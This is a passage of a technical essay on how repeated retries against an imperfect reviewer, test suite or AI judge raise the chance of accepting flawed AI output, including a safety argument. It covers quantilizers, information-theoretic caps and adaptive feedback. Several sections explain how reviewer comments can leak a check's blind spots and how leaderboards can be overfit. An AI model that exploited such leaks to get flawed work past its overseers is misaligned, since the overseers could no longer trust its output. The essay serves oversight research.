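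Under these assumptions, if an answer first passes at attempt n, the odds that it is wrong are n × f to 1, where f is the false-pass rate. When f is 2%, the chance that the answer is wrong is 2% if it first passes at the first attempt, 17% at the tenth and 50% at the fiftieth.

The company's reviewer accepts every sound draft and between 10% and 12.5% of wrong ones. For someone who knows nothing else about the question, a draft accepted on the first attempt has about a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The company filed its ninth draft, which is about as likely to be wrong as right.

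The risk rises much faster in the example with 1,000 questions, because half of them are hopeless. The formula is therefore only a starting point for a user who has no idea how hard the questions are. Rao and colleagues also compared the theory with real solutions. Human experts found more false passes on problems that had taken more attempts.

The pattern can reverse if the check is much weaker on some questions than on others. Suppose an AI writes a correct program 10% of the time on every task. On half the tasks, the tests are poor and accept half of all wrong programs. On the other half, they accept none. Programs that pass on the first attempt come mostly from the poorly tested tasks, and only 31% of them are correct. Programs that first pass on the tenth attempt come almost entirely from the well-tested tasks, and 99% of them are correct. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that false-pass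 rates vary in practice. For example, a lucky guess is more likely to pass on a multiple-choice question than on an open one.

In both cases the number of attempts is evidence about the answer, so a user who shares an accepted answer should report that number. A note such as "accepted at the ninth attempt" is short and easy to record. The reader can combine it with whatever they know about the check and the questions. In the case of the company's safety argument, a regulator would have learned from the note that the same reviewer had turned down eight other drafts, which the regulator could not have learned from the ninth draft.

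### Sharing attempts among questions

A limit on the total number of attempts is weaker than a cap on each question. When a question gets an accepted answer, its unused attempts go to the remaining questions, which are increasingly those the model has little chance of answering correctly.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated this with stored answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small model that solved MATH problems 1.3% of the time. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem, and the simulation kept trying each unsolved problem in turn. With a false-pass rate of 2%, 14% of the problems ended up with correct answers and 30% with wrong accepted answers. With a rate of 5%, 13% ended up with correct answers and 79% with wrong accepted ones. Capping each problem at 16 attempts would have kept the expected share of wrong accepted answers to 56% or less, even at the 5% false-pass rate.

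These figures come from a very weak model and artificial errors, but what matters is the ratio of false passes to correct answers. A strong model working on problems at the edge of its ability could have a similar ratio. In Bae's simulation, wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less damage than false passes, since the model could produce another correct answer.

Bae also worked out which questions benefit most from an extra attempt when the number of attempts on each question is fixed in advance and success rates are known. If a question already has k attempts, one more adds the most when the AI's success rate on it is 1/(k + 1), or 10% when k is nine. On much easier questions the AI has probably succeeded already, and on much harder ones it will probably fail again. Bae found at least 13 published methods that give the hardest questions the most attempts. This works well when there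 are enough attempts for the AI to solve most of the questions, but otherwise it wastes attempts on questions the AI is unlikely to solve.

### When the true answers run out

Even within a single question, false answers can come to outnumber correct ones among the new items accepted, if the question has many correct answers and the user wants different ones. Suppose the company asks its AI for separate pieces of evidence that the new model is safe, and adds each accepted item to a list. The AI finds the obvious items early. After that, many correct attempts repeat something already on the list, while false items keep passing at the same rate.

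Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call this the contamination trap. They study AI systems that generate possible discoveries, check them, store what passes and then retrain on the stored results. When new discoveries are rare, the ratio of false items to new genuine ones is approximately:

(false-pass rate × share of attempts that are wrong) / (acceptance rate for correct items × share of attempts that are correct and new)

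Suppose half of all attempts are wrong, and the check accepts 90% of correct items and 1% of wrong ones. While 10% of attempts are correct and new, about 5% of the additions to the list are false. Even if the AI's overall accuracy and the check stay the same, that share rises to 36% when only 1% of attempts are correct and new, and to 85% at 0.1%. The calculation counts a false item every time it passes but a correct one only the first time, so it overstates the false share if the same false items keep coming back.

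To hold the share of false additions steady, the false-pass rate must fall in proportion to the supply of new genuine items. In this example, keeping that share to one in ten requires a false-pass rate of 0.2% when 1% of attempts are correct and new, and 0.02% when 0.1% are. Retraining can make matters worse, because a false item in the stored results may make the AI more likely to produce it again. The trap also arises without retraining, when a user asks the same unchanged model for "one more" finding. A rising number of repeats among the accepted items is a sign that the trap is close.

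## Theory: what a bit budget guarantees, and the cap that follows

A retry cap has to be based on a guarantee about how much damage selection can do. The simplest guarantee uses the fact that choosing among N attempts makes any group of answers at most N times as likely. If a fraction p of the base policy's answers contain some failure, the chance that the selected answer contains it is at most N × p.

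Suppose one draft in 10,000 from the company's AI discloses a security weakness that outsiders could exploit. If the reviewer chooses among ten drafts, the chance of filing such a draft is at most one in 1,000. This is true even if the AI judge gives these drafts its highest scores, whether or not the reviewer knows this.

The guarantee is only useful for rare failures. One draft in ten has the flaw that got past the company's reviewer, so the limit for ten drafts is 100%.

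### From rare failures to average harm

The same reasoning limits the average harm. The selected draft is one of the N drafts, so it can't do more harm than all N together. If an ordinary draft does h harm on average, N drafts do N × h on average, so selection multiplies the expected harm by at most N. For example, if the average draft costs the company $200 in later corrections, a draft chosen from ten costs at most $2,000 on average, however the reviewer chooses it.

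This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as each one has the base policy's chance of failing. Near-identical drafts meet that condition, but drafts the AI rewrites to answer the reviewer's objections may not.

Harm has to count only losses, without subtracting gains. Suppose half of an AI's investment plans gain $1 million and the other half lose $1 million. If gains offset losses, the average harm is zero, so the limit for two attempts, which is twice the average, is also zero. Yet a user who picks the worse of two plans loses money three times out of four. If we count only losses, the average plan loses $0.5 million and the limit for two attempts is $1 million. The worse of two plans loses $0.75 million on average, which is within the limit.

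### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers worked out this guarantee for a different purpose. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to design AI agents that pursue a goal without taking it to extremes. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

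Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer makes each action in the best tenth ten times as likely and never takes any other action. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a human trader's actions would crash the market once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would crash it at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000.

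The fraction q therefore plays the same role as 1/N. A user can turn retries into a quantilizer by setting a pass mark that only the best tenth of drafts reach and keeping the first draft that reaches it. This takes ten attempts on average and has the same limit on harm as taking the best of ten.

The quantilizer scores higher under that limit. Its average draft outranks 95% of the base policy's drafts, compared with 91% for best-of-ten. The quantilizer makes every draft in the top tenth ten times as likely, while best-of-ten does so only for the very highest-scoring drafts. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost.

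MIRI also notes that the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, since a limit of ten times the base risk offers little protection when that risk is already high. It adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad, as in the investment example, and when an agent makes many choices whose effects combine.

Retries can also combine in this way. Suppose the company's safety argument has three chapters and misleads the regulator only if all three contain the same flaw. If one draft in 100 of each chapter has the flaw, three independent drafts all have it one time in a million. If the reviewer instead chooses each chapter from ten drafts, selection could raise the chance to one in ten for each chapter and one in 1,000 for all three.

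The risk has risen a thousandfold, although the reviewer never chose among more than ten drafts at a time. Choosing once among ten complete arguments would have raised it at most tenfold. Bits add up across linked choices, so three choices of 3.3 bits each make about 10 bits, or a factor of 1,000. A budget for the whole argument has to cover the total bits from all its choices.

### Why a KL budget is weaker

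A user could set the budget in KL divergence instead of log N. This matters little for the average draft but a great deal for rare failures.

Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a policy with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, from the base policy. If one in a million base-policy answers contains a certain failure, at most one in 10,000 selected answers does. But another policy with the same KL divergence produces the failure about 31% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy.

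This is possible because KL divergence is an average. Under that policy the failure becomes about 306,000 times as likely, an increase of 18.2 bits. That increase counts only in the 31% of cases where the failure occurs, so it contributes 5.6 bits. All the other answers become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.4 bits and leaves 5.2.

| Share of ordinary answers with the failure | Highest share after choosing among 100 | Highest share for any policy with the same KL divergence |
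|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 20% |

If the failure is a thousand times rarer, the limit in the middle column is a thousand times lower. The limit in the last column changes much less, because it falls only with the logarithm of the failure's rarity.

A user who makes 100 blind attempts can't produce the policy in the last column. To get a one-in-a-million failure that often, someone would have to keep the first draft 69% of the time and otherwise resample until the failure appeared, which would take about a million attempts. Those attempts would be obvious in a log, but the KL divergence would still be only 5.2 bits. Training can also produce such a policy, since it changes the AI's probabilities directly.

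Other measures lie between the two. Mroueh also gives a limit for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability and so gives more weight to large increases. For the best of 100, it is at most 49. Any policy within that limit produces a one-in-a-million failure at most 0.7% of the time, which is far below 31% but still 70 times the limit from counting attempts.

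### How much selection inflates a score

A KL budget is more useful when the worry is many small errors in a score. The *error* is the proxy score minus the true quality, so an AI judge that gives 8 to a draft worth 7 has made an error of 1 point. Even if the errors average zero over all drafts, their average is above zero among the winners, because a draft is more likely to win if the judge overrated it.

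The limit on this effect depends on how common large errors are. If they are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, statisticians call the errors *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ. Selection then raises the average error by at most:

σ × √(2 × KL)

The KL divergence here is in nats. Mroueh proved the formula for the gain in a score, but the proof works for any quantity with sub-Gaussian tails, including the judge's error. For the best of ten answers, the limit is 1.68σ. If the judge's errors have a scale σ of half a point, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most 0.84 points on average. With a thousand answers, the limit is 1.72 points, about double for a hundred times as many attempts.

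The worst case comes close to the limit. If all the drafts are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the judge is choosing purely by error, and the winner of ten has an average error of 1.54σ. If quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner's average error falls to 1.09σ. Its quality is above average by the same amount, so selection still helps, but only half of the winner's extra score comes from better quality.

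A different limit applies when the judge's errors have a known maximum. If no score is more than half a point off, Mroueh's results imply that choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers raises the average error by at most 0.7 points.

The same problem arises in data analysis when a researcher runs many analyses and reports the most striking one. Russo and Zou (2015) showed in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* that the average bias in the reported result is at most σ√(2I), where I is the *mutual information* between the results and the choice, meaning how much the results reveal about which analysis the researcher will report. If the researcher picks the analysis before seeing any results, I is zero and so is the average bias. If the researcher always reports the highest of ten equally promising results, I is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the average bias is at most 2.15σ.

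This bound is looser than the 1.68σ that the KL formula gives, but it covers selection that the researcher can't fully describe. It also tightens when a researcher deliberately adds noise to the results while exploring them, because a noisier choice depends less on the data.

Russo and Zou also describe something close to a bit budget. An analyst decides in advance how much information to use, based on the size of the dataset and the bias they can tolerate. Each step of the analysis uses some of this budget, and the analyst has to stop when none is left.

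A user can set a budget for score inflation in the same way, by solving the formula for KL. If the user tolerates an average overstatement of b points, the budget is b²/(2σ²) nats. Tolerating one σ gives a budget of 0.5 nats, which allows the best of three answers, and tolerating two σ gives 2 nats, which allows the best of 19. Estimating σ requires comparing the judge's scores with true quality on a sample of answers.

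Mroueh's paper also shows how true quality could fall while the score rises, using a case in which the score overstates quality more and more as training moves the AI away from its base policy. The limit on the gain in quality is then a term that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, minus a term proportional to a second KL divergence. Suppose, for example, that the two divergences are equal, σ is 1 point and the overstatement grows by half a point per nat. The limit then peaks at 1 point after 2 nats and returns to zero after 8 nats.

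### Errors with heavy tails

The square-root formula fails if very large errors are too common, as in a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Suppose a judge's errors are always at least 1 point and the chance of an error above x points is 1/x². The average error is 2 points, but one error in 10,000 is above 100 points.

| Attempts | Average error of the winner, normal errors with σ = 1 | Limit from the KL formula, σ = 1 | Average error of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
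|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 56 |

The two columns of averages assume that all the answers are equally good, so the answer with the largest error gets the highest score. When the errors have heavy tails, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly triples the winner's error. If true quality varies in the ordinary way, without heavy tails, a user who makes enough attempts ends up with an answer of about average quality, because the winner's error is much larger than any real difference between answers.

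A KL budget can't prevent this. A policy could behave like the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick from the answers with an error above a million points. Its KL divergence would be about 0.03 bits, but its average error would be about 2,000 points instead of 2. Choosing more extreme answers less often could make the average error arbitrarily large and the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

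Counting attempts still gives a guarantee here, because these errors are never negative. Ten attempts can raise an average error of 2 points to at most 20, and they actually raise it to 5.7. The policy that picks million-point errors makes them a billion times as likely, or 30 bits by the log N measure, so any sensible cap on attempts would rule it out.

Limits also exist for distributions between these extremes. When the errors have tails like those of an exponential distribution, Mroueh's limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends Russo and Zou's approach to heavier tails by replacing mutual information with other measures of dependence. It concludes that different tails need different measures, so no single count of bits limits the bias in every case.

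A judge that scores drafts out of ten can only make errors of limited size, but Mroueh points out that most reward models, the AI models that developers train to score answers, have no maximum score. A user who tests a judge on a few hundred answers will probably see none of the errors that matter most, so the judge's errors may look sub-Gaussian when they are not. This is a good reason to base the cap on the number of attempts whenever rare, severe errors are the main concern.

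### From a tolerated risk to a cap

Let δ be the *tolerated risk*, the highest chance of a bad outcome that the user will accept on one question. For a rare failure that occurs in a fraction p of ordinary answers, the chance after K attempts is at most K × p. Keeping this below δ gives the cap:

K ≤ δ / p

If one draft in 100,000 discloses a security weakness and the company accepts a risk of one in 1,000, the reviewer can choose among up to 100 drafts. This cap holds whatever the check does, even if it misses the failure every time.

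For ordinary mistakes, p is too high and the user has to rely on the check. Consider a question the AI can't answer at all. Every attempt is wrong and passes with probability f, the false-pass rate, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer within K attempts is at most K × f. The cap is therefore:

K ≤ δ / f

Suppose the check accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 and the user tolerates a 1% risk. The cap is 0.01 divided by 0.001, which is 10 attempts, or 3.3 bits.

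The same calculation in bits gives the 3.3. Wrong answers pass one time in 1,000, so a pass is worth about 10 bits. The user needs 6.6 of those bits to keep the risk to one in 100, and can use the remaining 3.3 for retries. If the tolerated risk were one in 1,000, the user would need all 10 bits and could make only one attempt.

| False-pass rate (f) | Cap if δ = 0.1% | Cap if δ = 1% | Cap if δ = 10% |
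|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A cap of 0 means the check is too weak for even one attempt at that level of risk. The company's reviewer is in the top row, with a false-pass rate of about one in ten. Even if the company had accepted a 10% risk of filing a seriously flawed safety argument, it should have stopped after one draft, but it used nine.

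The user doesn't need to know whether the AI can answer the question, because for any given f the risk is highest when it can't. If the AI sometimes gets the answer right, fewer attempts are wrong and the risk is lower.

However, the rule limits the risk for each question asked, not for each answer accepted. Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions with a cap of 10, and the AI can answer only ten of them. About ten of the other 990 get a wrong accepted answer. If the AI correctly answers the ten questions it can, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the risk per question never exceeded 1%. A user who wants most accepted answers to be correct also needs some idea of how many questions the AI can't answer.

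The rule also assumes that a single user makes all the attempts and gets no feedback from the check. Feedback, or other users' attempts at the same question, can raise the risk above K × f.

### Does a check that fails once in 128 allow only seven bits?

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued about a similar limit. They were discussing whether people could safely use an AI's plans for a very hard task if most plans that would work were also harmful. jsteinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who writes the blog Bounded Regret, took the optimistic side. In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, jsteinhardt wrote that it hardly matters whether one plan in 100 is good or one in ten billion, because anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can search for the good ones. The search takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second.

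Another commenter, JBlack, replied that any test for harmful plans will sometimes pass one. Suppose it passes one in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. But if there are 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, 10^44 harmful plans pass for each good one.

jsteinhardt objected that this would put a fixed ceiling on selection, so that a test with an error rate of one in 128 would allow at most 7 bits. In practice, people can get many more bits by double-checking the answer and combining several sources of information. JBlack agreed that this reduces errors but answered that the checks aren't independent. In complex cases, the number of extra checks would grow faster than in proportion, and people would probably need more kinds of checks as well. JBlack described this as an intuition.

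A user who makes 128 attempts (7 bits) with such a check has a 63% chance of accepting a wrong answer to a question the AI can't answer, so 7 bits is roughly the point at which a false pass becomes more likely than not. Under the δ/f rule, a user who tolerates a 1% risk has to stop after a single attempt.

How much a second check adds depends on how often it passes wrong answers that have already passed the first. If two checks each pass one wrong answer in 128 and their errors are independent, both pass one in 16,384, which is 14 bits. At a 1% risk, the cap then rises from 1 to 163. If the second check catches only half of the wrong answers that got past the first, the total is 8 bits and the cap is 2. The second check could have the same false-pass rate in both cases when tested alone.

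Flaws that every check misses therefore also limit the total number of bits. If one wrong answer in 1,000 has a flaw that none of the available checks can detect, the combined false-pass rate never falls below one in 1,000, and the total never exceeds 10 bits. jsteinhardt is right that one check's error rate doesn't fix the limit, but adding checks raises it only until the only errors left are those that all the checks share.

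The time needed to evaluate answers can set a lower limit than any of those above. In the same discussion, habryka, who helps run LessWrong, pointed out that at ten hours per plan, a person would need about 100,000 years to evaluate 100 million plans. jsteinhardt suggested training a neural network to imitate the person's judgements and rate plans quickly. That would make the search feasible, but the cap would then depend on the network's false-pass rate instead of the person's, because the network would be the check.

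### Estimating the false-pass rate

The most direct way to estimate f is to run the check on answers known to be wrong and count how many pass. If none of m wrong answers passes, the user can be 95% confident that f is below about 3/m. Showing that f is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 wrong answers if none passes, or about 4,700 if one does.

A test suite can check 3,000 programs in minutes. A human reviewer who spends two hours on each safety argument would need 6,000 hours to check as many, or more than three years of full-time work. For human review of long documents, a user can realistically show only that f is below a few per cent, which isn't enough to allow even one attempt at a 1% risk.

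Existing measurements suggest that the true figure is often worse. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best reviewing system missed 29, and all the systems together missed 7. If those rates held for an AI's natural mistakes, a user who accepted a 10% risk could make one attempt with all the systems together but none with the best one alone.

A developer can measure how often the check accepts wrong answers without planting errors, by using questions that have no valid answer, such as programming tasks with contradictory requirements. Every attempt is then a mistake the AI made naturally, so any answer the check accepts is a false pass. But the AI may make different mistakes on impossible tasks than on difficult but solvable ones.

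A user can also audit the answers that the check has accepted. Suppose a check accepts 30% of answers to one kind of question, and a slower, more careful review finds that one in 30 of the accepted answers is wrong. Then 1% of all attempts are both wrong and accepted. Dividing δ by this figure gives a cap for questions of that kind, without an estimate of f. This cap is too high if the careful review misses the same errors as the check, or if the next question is much harder than the ones in the audit.

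The false-pass rate also varies between questions. Suppose a check never accepts a wrong answer on 99% of questions but accepts one in ten on the remaining 1%. Its average false-pass rate is one in 1,000, so the rule allows ten attempts at a 1% risk. Over many unanswerable questions, the risk stays within that limit, since only about 0.65% of them get a wrong accepted answer. But on a question where the check is weak, the chance is 65%. A company that files one safety argument needs the false-pass rate for arguments of that kind, because the average over all its reviewers' work may be far too low.

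### Choosing the tolerated risk

The theory doesn't determine δ. *explained simply quantilizers* treats the corresponding choice, what fraction of top actions to consider, as a matter of risk tolerance, because a smaller fraction makes the quantilizer both more effective and riskier. For retries, the choice of δ depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and who would bear it.

A user who bears all the harm from a false pass can weigh it against the value of a correct answer. Suppose a false pass does 100 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and f is one in 1,000. The expected harm from one more attempt is then at most a tenth of the good a correct answer does, so the user should continue only while the next attempt has more than a 10% chance of producing a correct, accepted answer. That chance falls with each rejection.

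The company, however, gains if the reviewer accepts a draft of its safety argument, while the public bears much of the risk if the draft is wrong. This gives the company a reason to choose a high δ, so a regulator or another outside body would be better placed to set it.

Whoever sets the cap should do so before the first attempt, as the analyst does in Russo and Zou's scheme. After eight rejections, with a deadline close, they can easily decide that the cap was too strict. Raising it from 8 to 16 at that point doubles the upper bound on the risk.

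The user also has to decide whether the risk limit applies to each result or to the whole safety argument. If an argument relies on 20 results and each has a 1% risk of being a false pass, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 18%. Keeping the total at 1% leaves 0.05% for each result. A check with a false-pass rate of one in 1,000 exceeds that limit on the first attempt, so even one attempt per result would need a check that accepts at most one wrong answer in 2,000.

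### Improving the check instead

One objection to capping retries is that the effort would be better spent improving the check. A cap excludes correct answers along with wrong ones. Suppose the AI answers a question correctly 5% of the time and the check accepts every correct answer. With a cap of 10 attempts, the user gets a correct answer only 40% of the time. If the check's false-pass rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the cap could rise to 100 attempts at the same risk, and the user would get a correct answer over 99% of the time.

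Each halving of the false-pass rate allows one more bit of selection at the same risk. When a much better check is available, such as a proof checker for mathematics, using it is clearly better than limiting retries.

A cap takes almost no effort to set and works immediately, while a better check may take years to develop. For the errors discussed here, the reviewer doesn't know what to look for, so it isn't obvious how to improve the check. An unmeasured improvement doesn't justify more attempts. For example, a company that adds a second reviewer and doubles its cap has increased its risk if the second reviewer catches less than half of what the first one misses.

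## Theory: retries that respond to feedback

Most people who reject a draft say what is wrong with it. If the reviewer writes "the third percentage is wrong", the AI can correct that percentage in the next draft. The new draft is an *adaptive retry*, an attempt that depends on the check's feedback on earlier ones. Adaptive retries aren't sampled from the base policy, so log N can greatly understate the amount of selection. The size of the error depends on how much information the feedback contains.

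If the check accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 and the tolerated risk is 1%, the cap is 10 attempts. As before, this example assumes that the AI can't answer the question, so every draft is wrong.

### When the only reply is "rejected"

Suppose the AI remembers its earlier drafts, knows that the check rejected them, and uses this when it writes the next one. The cap for ten attempts is still 10, even though this looks more dangerous than ten blind attempts.

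The rejections give the AI no information it couldn't have assumed in advance, because the search stops as soon as a draft passes. The AI writes a second draft only if it is told "rejected", and a third only if it is told "rejected" twice, so it could have written both beforehand. There is therefore only one possible sequence of ten drafts, and the check goes through it until a draft passes. If each draft has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most ten in 1,000.

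K attempts therefore multiply the risk by at most K, which is log₂ K bits, the same limit as without feedback. If the AI writes with some randomness, many sequences are possible, but the limit holds for each of them and so for their average.

The search has to stop at the first pass. If a flawed answer passes and the user asks for more, the feedback has given the AI an example of a flaw the check misses, and all the later answers could have the same flaw.

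This is a special case of a result by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They studied analysts who repeatedly test ideas on the same *holdout*, which is data set aside for testing. Their SparseValidate method answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and limits how many times it will answer "yes". A history of answers with few yeses can be described briefly by listing where the yeses occur. Before the first yes, the only possible history is all noes.

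### Comments multiply the possible drafts

Now suppose each rejection comes with a c-bit comment, meaning that the reviewer picks it from 2^c possible comments. With one bit, the reviewer might choose between "wrong facts" and "weak argument".

The first draft is the same as before. With one-bit comments there are two possible second drafts, one for each comment, and four possible third drafts. The total number of drafts the AI might submit within K attempts is:

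1 + 2^c + 2^(2c) + … + 2^((K−1)c)

The AI submits at most K of them, but the comments determine which ones. In the worst case, the comments lead the AI to a draft that the check wrongly accepts. The risk is therefore at most f times this total, where f is the false-pass rate.

In the running example, the total number of possible drafts can't be more than 10. With one-bit comments, three attempts give 7 possible drafts and four give 15, so the cap falls from 10 attempts to 3. With two-bit comments, two attempts give 5 possible drafts and three give 21, so the cap is 2 attempts.

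| Bits per comment | Most selection in ten attempts, bits | Cap if f is 1 in 1,000 | Cap if f is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 27.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 1 | 2 |

The caps assume a tolerated risk of 1%. Without comments, adding one bit of selection requires doubling the number of attempts, but with comments, each further attempt adds about c bits, so the worst-case selection grows in proportion to K instead of log K. Improving the check also helps much less when there are comments. A check that is a thousand times better raises the cap from 10 to 10,000 without comments, but only from 3 to 13 with one-bit comments.

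A contrived example shows that the worst case is possible. Suppose a reviewer catches invented citations to all but one of 1,023 journals, and the AI doesn't know which journal is the exception. Ten attempts without comments would find it about 1% of the time. But suppose each comment reveals whether the journal comes earlier or later in the alphabet than the one the AI just tried. The AI can then start in the middle and halve the list each time, which always finds the journal within ten attempts.

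Ordinary comments show what a reviewer pays attention to, so they can contain such hints even though no reviewer would give them deliberately or know that they had this blind spot. If the company's reviewer corrects percentages in three rounds of comments and never asks whether the experiments are independent, that is some evidence that they don't check this. Most of a comment's content is about the draft, though, so the actual risk will usually be well below the limit.

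Realistic comments carry far more than one or two bits. An AI judge's whole-number score from 1 to 7 on a rejected draft carries up to 2.8 bits, which is more than the cap of 2 in the running example. A written comment of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 530 bits. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, derive a similar limit for short messages between AI agents. They note that this limit is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, and the agents use only a small fraction of them.

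### What the limit assumes

With blind retries, the drafts vary at random and the check can stay the same. When the AI gets feedback, the limit instead assumes that each particular wrong draft has a chance of at most f of passing, where the chance reflects uncertainty about which errors the check makes. The AI must also have no prior knowledge of the check's blind spots.

Randomly chosen software tests meet this condition if the AI hasn't seen them. A program that fails on at least 1% of inputs has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of passing 688 random tests. A developer can give comments and compensate by adding about 69 tests per bit of selection. To limit the risk of accepting such a program to 1% over ten attempts, the developer needs 688 tests without comments, 1,148 with one-bit comments and about 6,700 with ten-bit comments.

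If the developer draws new tests for every attempt, comments about the old tests contain no information about the new ones, so the risk is again at most K × f, however long the comments are.

The company's reviewer doesn't meet the condition. They always miss the shared assumption behind the five experiments, a flaw that one draft in ten has before any feedback. The limit doesn't cover this case, because f would have to be close to 1 for any draft with the flaw. Comments could also make the outcome worse, since they help the AI remove the flaws the reviewer notices and leave this one in place.

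### Max-information

Counting possible comments is one way to bound how much an AI can learn about a check. Dwork and colleagues introduced a more general measure, *max-information*. Suppose an analyst learns something about a dataset, such as the result of a calculation. The max-information is at most k bits if learning it makes no possible dataset more than 2^k times as likely as before.

Max-information gives a guarantee of the same form as log N. Suppose any conclusion chosen without looking at the data has a probability of at most p of being misleading. If the analyst chooses the conclusion after learning something with k bits of max-information, that probability is at most 2^k × p. In a review, the AI takes the place of the analyst, the check's hidden errors take the place of the dataset, and the comments are what the AI learns.

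Max-information adds up across steps, even if each step depends on the ones before, so a 3-bit step followed by a 4-bit step gives at most 7 bits. Further processing can't increase the total, so an AI that studies a comment for hours gets no more information about the check than the comment contained.

A short comment can still have high max-information if it is very rare. For example, if a reviewer has two possible comments and uses one only when a draft comes close to their blind spot, the AI would learn a great deal from that one. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by allowing a small probability β that the guarantee fails. The max-information of a reply with M possible values is then at most log₂(M/β) bits. For short replies, counting the possible drafts directly gives a slightly better limit.

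Mutual information is an average, so capping it protects against rare failures as poorly as a KL budget does. According to Dwork and colleagues, 1 bit of mutual information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to about 2.5%. With 1 bit of max-information, the probability can at most double, to two in a million.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, applied the measure to scientific significance tests. A researcher usually calls a result significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is below a threshold α, often 0.05. This controls false discoveries only if the researcher chose the test before looking at the data. If the choice used k bits of max-information, the researcher can correct for it by lowering the threshold to:

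α / 2^k

The proof starts with a test that the researcher fixed in advance. If there is no real effect, the p-value falls below α/2^k with probability at most α/2^k. Using the data to choose the test multiplies this probability by at most 2^k, so it is still at most α. The threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.005 with 3.3 bits and to about 0.00005 with 10 bits. If the max-information guarantee can fail with probability β, the researcher first subtracts β from α.

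Rogers and colleagues also found a case where the limits for separate steps can't simply be added together. Some methods protect data through *approximate differential privacy*, which means that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output, apart from a small allowance. These methods have low max-information when the records are independent. But an earlier step, even one with a short output, can reveal something that makes the records dependent. In a constructed example, a short output followed by a differentially private step let an analyst reconstruct the entire dataset. The guarantee holds if the private step comes first. Short outputs on their own combine safely in any order, so a plain count of comment bits is easier to rely on.

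### Replies that reveal little

A second method from Dwork and colleagues, Thresholdout, lets an analyst use a holdout many times. The analyst develops a prediction rule on training data and submits it. Thresholdout compares the rule's average score on the training data with its average score on the holdout. If the difference is below a threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows, so the analyst learns only that the scores are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The comparison also includes some noise, so the analyst can't work out the exact threshold.

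Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data. They generated 10,000 attributes that had no relation to the labels, so no rule could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst selected up to 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and an ordinary holdout. The resulting rule appeared over 63% accurate on both. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the true figure.

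Competitions in machine learning face the same difficulty, because participants submit predictions, see their scores on a public leaderboard and adjust. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that works in three steps:

1. It calculates the score of a new submission on the hidden data.
2. If the score beats the participant's best published score by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
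3. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, a participant can improve only about ten times. The times and sizes of these improvements are enough to reconstruct the leaderboard's replies. For 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula gives an upper bound of about 183 bits for the whole history, while a leaderboard that publishes each score to five decimal places could reveal about 16,600 bits.

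Blum and Hardt show what participants can do with those bits by describing an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The participant submits many random guesses at a hidden list of yes-or-no labels, keeps the guesses that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept guess is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 400 guesses and 4,000 labels, the final submission would get about 57% of the labels right, but it would do no better than chance on any other data.

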